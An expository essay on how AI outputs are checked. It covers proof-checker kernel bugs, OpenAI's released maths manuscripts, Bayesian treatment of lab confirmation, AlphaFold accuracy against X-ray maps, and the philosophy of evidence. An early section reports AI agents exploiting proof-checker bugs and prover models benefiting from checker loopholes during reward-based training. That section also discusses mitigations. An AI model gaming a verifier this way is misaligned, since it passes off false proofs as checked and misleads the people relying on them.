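A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

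Kumar's AI-assisted disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which everything follows. De Moura writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof exploiting the kernel bug could also exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated.

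A second checker protects less against deliberate attacks than against accidental errors. If two checkers each accept one in a million wrong proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. But someone who knows a bug in each can write a single wrong proof that passes both. The two checkers can also share a bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for an August update, describes one that let both Lean and nanoda accept a false proof. The same update fixed another bug that OpenAI's internal models had helped find. An OpenAI agent had turned that bug into two different exploits, but nanoda caught both.

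These exploits were deliberate, so they reveal little about how often an honest mistake gets through. But a model can find a loophole without intending to cheat, because developers often train models by rewarding any proof the checker accepts, including exploits. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that benefited from a bug outside the kernel in an older version of Lean. The paper recommends using patched versions, checking which axioms each proof uses, and applying the strictest available checking during training.

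*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes that automated checking only moves the problem elsewhere. To trust a Lean proof, it argues, one must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath, and the process that turned the model's output into Lean code. That process does have to be trusted to translate the statement being proved, but not the proof itself, because a garbled proof should fail the check. The kernel, compiler, and operating system must also be trusted, but moving the problem is still useful because faults in the kernel can be found and fixed in a way that a model's bad reasoning cannot. Thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, so many people have a reason to look for its faults, and once the developers fix one, anybody can run the old proofs through the new version.

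### Fetzer's objection to program verification

The hardware raises an older dispute about whether programs can be proved correct. Computer scientists had hoped to do this instead of merely testing programs, but in 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that the hope was confused. He held that one can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that no proof can establish what a program will do on a machine, because running it is a physical process. At most, one can prove that the program will behave correctly if the machine works as described, and only observation can support the claim that it does.

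Ten computer scientists protested in the same journal that the article misrepresented their field. John Dobson and Brian Randell replied that people who verified programs knew these limits, although the field's public image suggested otherwise. Defenders of verification also pointed out that applied mathematics always works with models. An engineer's calculation for a bridge concerns a model of the bridge, and it is still useful.

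Fetzer seems to be right about the logic, and his critics seem to be right about the practical consequences. A proof about a program rules out one large class of errors but leaves others to be found by testing. Two of the problems that the August update addressed were of the kind Fetzer had in mind, and a proof that the kernel's rules were sound would not have revealed either. On machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Old versions of an arithmetic library could give incorrect results in rare cases.

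Recent projects state the assumptions their guarantees depend on. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for programs that run inside the Linux operating system, with a proof in Lean that the checker is sound. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to write the proofs, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their reliability, because Lean checks every proof. The link to the C programming language adds two axioms to Lean's usual three, one for external functions and one for instructions written directly for the processor. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Lean checks the step from a specification to a chip design, and other tools compare later versions of the design. Three AI agents built the project's three checkers, whose results differed twice before the project reconciled them. These checks don't cover the manufactured chip, which could have a defect.

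Fetzer's objection has less force for a theorem than for an autopilot. Passengers want to know how an autopilot will behave. The Four Color Theorem isn't about how a machine behaves, so a hardware fault could only undermine the evidence for it. Running the checker again on a different computer removes most of that risk, although the second run will repeat any bug in the program.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

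On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and by late November about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

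OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

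The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this is not the error rate, because nobody had checked most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

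Independent review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An independent panel that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the results. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

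Even when experts check a proof, they can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after expert feedback OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were probably correct, but it had to abandon one it had been confident about.

The manuscripts therefore warrant different amounts of trust, although the same model wrote them. If a manuscript has a Lean proof of its main result, a reader can check the formal statement and the axioms, then run the proof through a patched kernel and an independent checker. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the model's record, which outsiders can't yet assess, and on reviewers, who may not have read everything.

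A reader who doesn't have the proof can't check it. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory in physics has a sound mathematical basis. As of early November, OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Duede and Davey considered the general case in which an AI system is said to have a proof but nobody can run a checker on it, and saw no way for anyone to get more than inductive grounds for believing the result.

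## Checking a claim about the world by observation

The amount of lead in a bottle of water has to be measured. A proof checker can't determine it, because it doesn't follow from any axioms. The parent with the positive report can send the bottle to a laboratory, and one good measurement may be better evidence than everything they could learn about their house.

### What one laboratory test adds

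Suppose the laboratory's test, or *assay*, gives the wrong verdict once in 10,000 samples, whether the sample is good or bad. The parent knows only the town's rates, so the flagged sample has a 50% probability of being bad. If the assay also finds too much lead, and its errors are independent of the sensor's, the probability becomes

P[bad | flagged, confirmed] = (0.5 × 0.9999) / (0.5 × 0.9999 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.9999.

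If the assay finds an acceptable amount instead, the probability falls to 0.01%. Either way, the parent ends up almost sure.

A positive assay multiplies the odds that the sample is bad by 9,999. Few facts about a house are nearly as strong as evidence. To match the assay, the parent would need four facts that each multiplied the odds by another ten, which would not be easy to find because facts about pipes and neighbours overlap so much.

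The original flag is still useful evidence after the assay. If the laboratory tests a random bottle from the town, where 1% of samples are bad, a positive assay makes the bottle only 99.0% likely to be bad. If the bottle was flagged first, a positive assay is about a hundred times less likely to be a false alarm.

Even a very accurate test is of little use if it tests a different claim from the one in question. An assay for lead can't confirm a chatbot's statement that water is safe to drink, because the water might contain bacteria. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, drugs discovered with AI have passed phase 1 trials about 80% to 90% of the time, well above the historical average, but phase 2 trials only about 40% of the time, which is roughly normal. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, while phase 2 tests whether it works. The figures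 come from a small, non-random sample, but they suggest that passing phase 1 gives little support to the claim that a drug works, which matters most to patients.

### When the same fault misleads both tests

The 99.99% also depends on the sensor and the assay making their mistakes independently. Suppose someone adds acid to each bottle before either test to dissolve any lead particles, and one batch of acid is contaminated with lead. Both tests then detect lead that didn't come from the tap, and the laboratory confirms the sensor's false alarm.

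Let s be the share of the sensor's false alarms that the acid causes. The assay confirms all of these, and one in 10,000 of the others, so

P[bad | flagged, confirmed] = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + s + (1 − s) × 0.0001).

| Share of false alarms caused by the acid | Probability that a confirmed flag is right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| All | 50.0% |

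If the acid causes 1% of the false alarms, it spoils about one bottle in 10,000. The laboratory then condemns two good samples in 10,000 instead of one, an increase its quality checks could easily miss. Yet a confirmed flag is now a hundred times as likely to be wrong. A more precise instrument wouldn't help, because it would measure the lead from the acid more precisely. The parent would do better to have the laboratory test some of the same water set aside before the acid was added.

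Protein design has a similar problem. Some methods design a protein to stick to a chosen target by repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Researchers then often use AlphaFold again to filter the finished designs. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions a hypothesis that using AlphaFold for both steps partly explains why such methods have outperformed others. A design that exploits a mistake in AlphaFold's scoring could score well in both the search and the filter, and only a test on the actual molecules would reveal the mistake.

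### Which claims an observation can settle

"This bottle contains more than 10 ppb of lead" is a claim about the water in one particular bottle, and a laboratory can check it by measuring the lead in that water. If the parent has already poured the water away, nobody can make that measurement.

A generalisation such as "no house in the town built after 1990 has a lead pipe" is like the claim that a system is never wrong, because one counterexample refutes it but only a complete inspection establishes it. Finding one lead pipe is enough to establish that some newer house has one, but a thousand inspections that find none don't refute that claim if there are more houses to inspect. Some claims are hard to establish and hard to refute. Any number of failed filters may not refute "for every contaminated tap, there is a filter that fixes it", because another filter might work, and fixing one tap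 doesn't establish the claim for the rest.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2025) discusses SEEDS, an AI system that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates hundreds of other ways the weather might develop. A user can check a forecast temperature when the day arrives, but by then they have already decided whether to plant the crop or cancel the wedding. Probabilities are harder to check. If 30 of 100 generated forecasts include rain, the chance of rain isn't necessarily 30%, and one day's weather can't show whether it is. The developers therefore compared the system's probabilities with a large set of past weather records that they had kept out of its training.

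Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If a chatbot predicts that the parent's tap water will exceed the limit by spring, and the parent replaces the pipe in January, nobody can observe whether the water would have exceeded the limit with the old pipe.

Other claims can be checked only through their consequences. A chatbot might say that a change in the water's acidity caused the contamination. The laboratory can measure acidity and lead, but it can't directly measure whether one caused the other. Researchers often check protein shapes through their consequences too, even though they could examine a shape more directly. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) describes drug research in which scientists take a shape from AlphaFold, generate molecules to fit it, and test only the molecules.

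Suppose a predicted shape is 50% likely to be right, and that a molecule designed to fit it works 40% of the time if the shape is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The shape becomes 80% likely to be right if the molecule works and 40% likely if it fails. Neither result settles whether the shape is right, because the molecule can work or fail for other reasons. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the equipment and everything else involved, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one.

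### AlphaFold's predictions and X-ray maps

Researchers can check a protein's shape by growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays at them and calculating a map of where the electrons are. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions for 102 proteins with such maps. The study predates AlphaFold 3, but it is an unusually careful check of AI outputs against experiments.

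The correlation between a prediction and its map averaged 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. The models that other researchers had built from the same X-ray data and deposited in a public archive averaged 0.86. Part of the gap arose because whole sections of the predicted shapes were bent or out of place. When Terwilliger and colleagues digitally reshaped the predictions to reduce this distortion, the average rose to 0.67.

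AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score out of 100. Terwilliger and colleagues compared these scores with the distance between the predicted and deposited positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid, the basic unit of a protein. They measured the distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Typical (median) error | Share of errors over 2 Å |
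| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is informative, but about one in ten of the positions AlphaFold was most confident about was off by more than 2 Å. Even an error of 1 Å could mislead someone fitting a drug into a small pocket, though it hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins.

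Experimental structures of the same protein also differ, because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Only 5% of the positions in these pairs differed by more than 2 Å. They also compared side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the protein's backbone. Where AlphaFold had moderate or high confidence, 20% of its side chains differed substantially from the deposited model and 7% clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. For the pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. So natural variation explains some of AlphaFold's apparent errors but probably not most of them. AlphaFold was no more accurate on the parts that mattered to the proteins' functions. Of the 733 amino acids that the original publications mentioned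 by name, 53 (7%) had side chains that conflicted with the data.

The maps were not fully independent of AlphaFold. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but lose their *phases*, which describe how the waves line up. Researchers often recover the phases by starting from a similar known shape, and *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions now often serve as that starting point. Terwilliger and colleagues built their maps this way too. Any bias this introduced probably favoured the predictions, which makes a map's agreement with AlphaFold weaker evidence that the prediction is correct. The conflicts in the study are harder to dismiss, because they appeared despite any such bias.

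### AI-designed molecules in the laboratory

Rojas-Granado, Sánchez-Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics*, tested whether AI could design molecules that kill certain types of pancreatic cancer cell and spare others. They tried 11,053 existing compounds on six pancreatic cancer cell lines, trained models on the results, and used the models to steer a program that generated new molecules. They then tested 45 molecules in the laboratory, each a new design or a close chemical relative of one. Twenty of the 45 (44%) showed the intended effect, and 18 of those 20 showed it again in further tests at different doses.

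With only 45 molecules, the true success rate could easily be anywhere between about 30% and 60%. Some of the results are also only indirect evidence, because the team tested a close relative of the design. Even so, the rate is impressive compared with the original screen, in which 373 of the 11,053 compounds (3.4%) were active against the cancer cells. The comparison is rough because a compound counted as active in the screen if it killed enough cells of at least one line, while the designs were aimed at particular patterns.

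Success rates in this field depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* cites rates between 10% and 100% for BindCraft, a tool that uses AlphaFold to design small proteins, depending on the target the protein has to bind. A researcher with a new target can't tell from that range how many of their designs will work, but they don't need to know as long as they can make and test them.

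### Observations that turn out to be wrong

Observations can also fail to repeat. The original screen by Rojas-Granado and colleagues produced 751 apparent hits, but the team confirmed only 373 when it retested them at the same dose. As with the flagged bottles, many hits were probably false alarms because few compounds are active. The team counted a compound as a hit if its measured effect on a cell line was at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the measurements had been pure noise with a normal distribution, about 69 compounds would still have passed that threshold for each cell line.

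Published observations were no more reliable. Before running the screen, the team chose 12 drugs that, according to a database of earlier results, affected the cell lines differently, but only three behaved as expected.

Retesting corrected these observations, but the retest was another observation. Popper argued that this is always the case and that any observation report can be revised. He pointed out that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone has seen, because calling something water implies how it would behave in other circumstances. In his view, scientists can always test such a statement further, and they stop when they agree it is firm enough for their purposes. If he is right, a laboratory report can make an AI output extremely probable but not certain.

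The philosopher John McDowell rejects an assumption behind this sort of view. Suppose a chatbot says the pipe under the parent's sink is copper, and the parent looks and sees that it is. Nobody can see that a pipe is copper unless it is, so "the parent sees that the pipe is copper" entails that the chatbot was right.

The usual objection is that someone else might look at a steel pipe painted to look like copper and be unable to tell the difference. Both people then seem to have the same evidence, namely that the pipe looks like copper, and this doesn't guarantee that it is copper. McDowell denies that they have the same evidence. On his view, called *disjunctivism*, when a pipe looks like copper to someone, either they see that it is copper or it merely looks that way to them. The first person has a conclusive reason to believe that the pipe is copper, and the second only seems to have one.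 Eyesight is fallible, but McDowell thinks it can still give conclusive reasons when it works, just as a basketball player who misses one free throw in ten still makes the other nine.

McDowell seems to be right that seeing that the pipe is copper entails that it is copper, while facts about the rest of the house do not. But the parent can't use this entailment to become any surer. "I see that the pipe is copper" works like a bridging premise, so it can't be more probable than "the pipe is copper" on the same evidence. If a plumber mentions that painted steel pipes are common on the street, the parent should become less confident in both statements. To regain that confidence, they would have to scratch the paint, whichever philosopher is right. Williamson's view of evidence had the same limitation.

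Lead in water raises a further difficulty because nobody can see it. A technician can see that a display reads 14 ppb, and on McDowell's view, seeing this entails that the display does read 14 ppb. It doesn't entail that the water contains 14 ppb, since the instrument may be badly adjusted or the acid contaminated. The laboratory's figure is therefore an excellent reason to believe the sample contains 14 ppb, but it doesn't guarantee it.

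The conclusion that the sample exceeds the 10 ppb limit can be more certain than the reading it is based on. If the instrument is never off by more than 2 ppb, a reading of 14 ppb guarantees that the sample contains between 12 and 16 ppb, which is above the limit. But people know the instrument's maximum error only from testing it on other samples.

### Whether it matters where a hypothesis came from

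Many philosophers worry about relying on AI systems that are *opaque*, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity is harmless when scientists treat an output as a hypothesis to test. He relies on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they support them. A good idea can come from a dream or a neural network, but people need evidence gathered afterwards to justify believing it.

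His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. This persuaded them that a relationship existed. They found which geometric properties contributed most to the predictions and used these to form a conjecture. Further calculations turned up counterexamples, so they revised the conjecture and then proved it. The proof doesn't refer to the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody understood how the network worked.

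*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* raises the most obvious objection, that scientists often don't test the outputs. Most users of AlphaFold accept its predicted protein shapes without checking them. By 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million, whereas researchers had determined only about 170,000 structures, mostly by experiment, in the half-century up to 2020. Testing every prediction would be impossible and would defeat the purpose of having them. Duede can accept this, because he limits his argument to outputs that people don't treat as findings, and he gives protein folding as an example of outputs that they do treat as findings. But this is a large concession, because his argument covers the 45 molecules that went to the laboratory but not the millions of shapes that other research assumes to be correct.

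Rathkopf's deeper objection is that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists must judge which outputs are reliable enough to pursue, and they had theoretical reasons to expect good predictions from AlphaFold before anyone had tested it on a large scale. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees with Duede about discovery but thinks opaque outputs can sometimes help justify claims as well, for instance by linking evidence that had seemed unrelated.

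The assay calculation supports them. A positive assay left a flagged bottle 99.99% likely to be bad and a random bottle only 99.0%, so the sensor's reliability still affected the final probability. The cancer experiments also fit this pattern. About half of the hits from the original screen survived a second test, compared with 18 of the 20 hits among the AI-designed molecules. The follow-up tests were different and the numbers are small, but the difference is what we would expect if the AI-designed molecules were more likely to work before any testing. As with proof checkers, the source stops mattering only if the test never accepts anything false. Checking a proof like the one for the knot theorem comes very close to that standard, but most laboratory tests don't.

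A perfect test can establish that a prediction is true without explaining why. Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that scientists need much more than correct predictions from a neural network to claim they understand a phenomenon. Testing only what a system proposes also can't reveal what it missed. If the town sends only the flagged bottles to the laboratory, it will catch nearly all of the 99 false alarms in 10,000 samples, but it won't find the one bad sample that the system passed as good.
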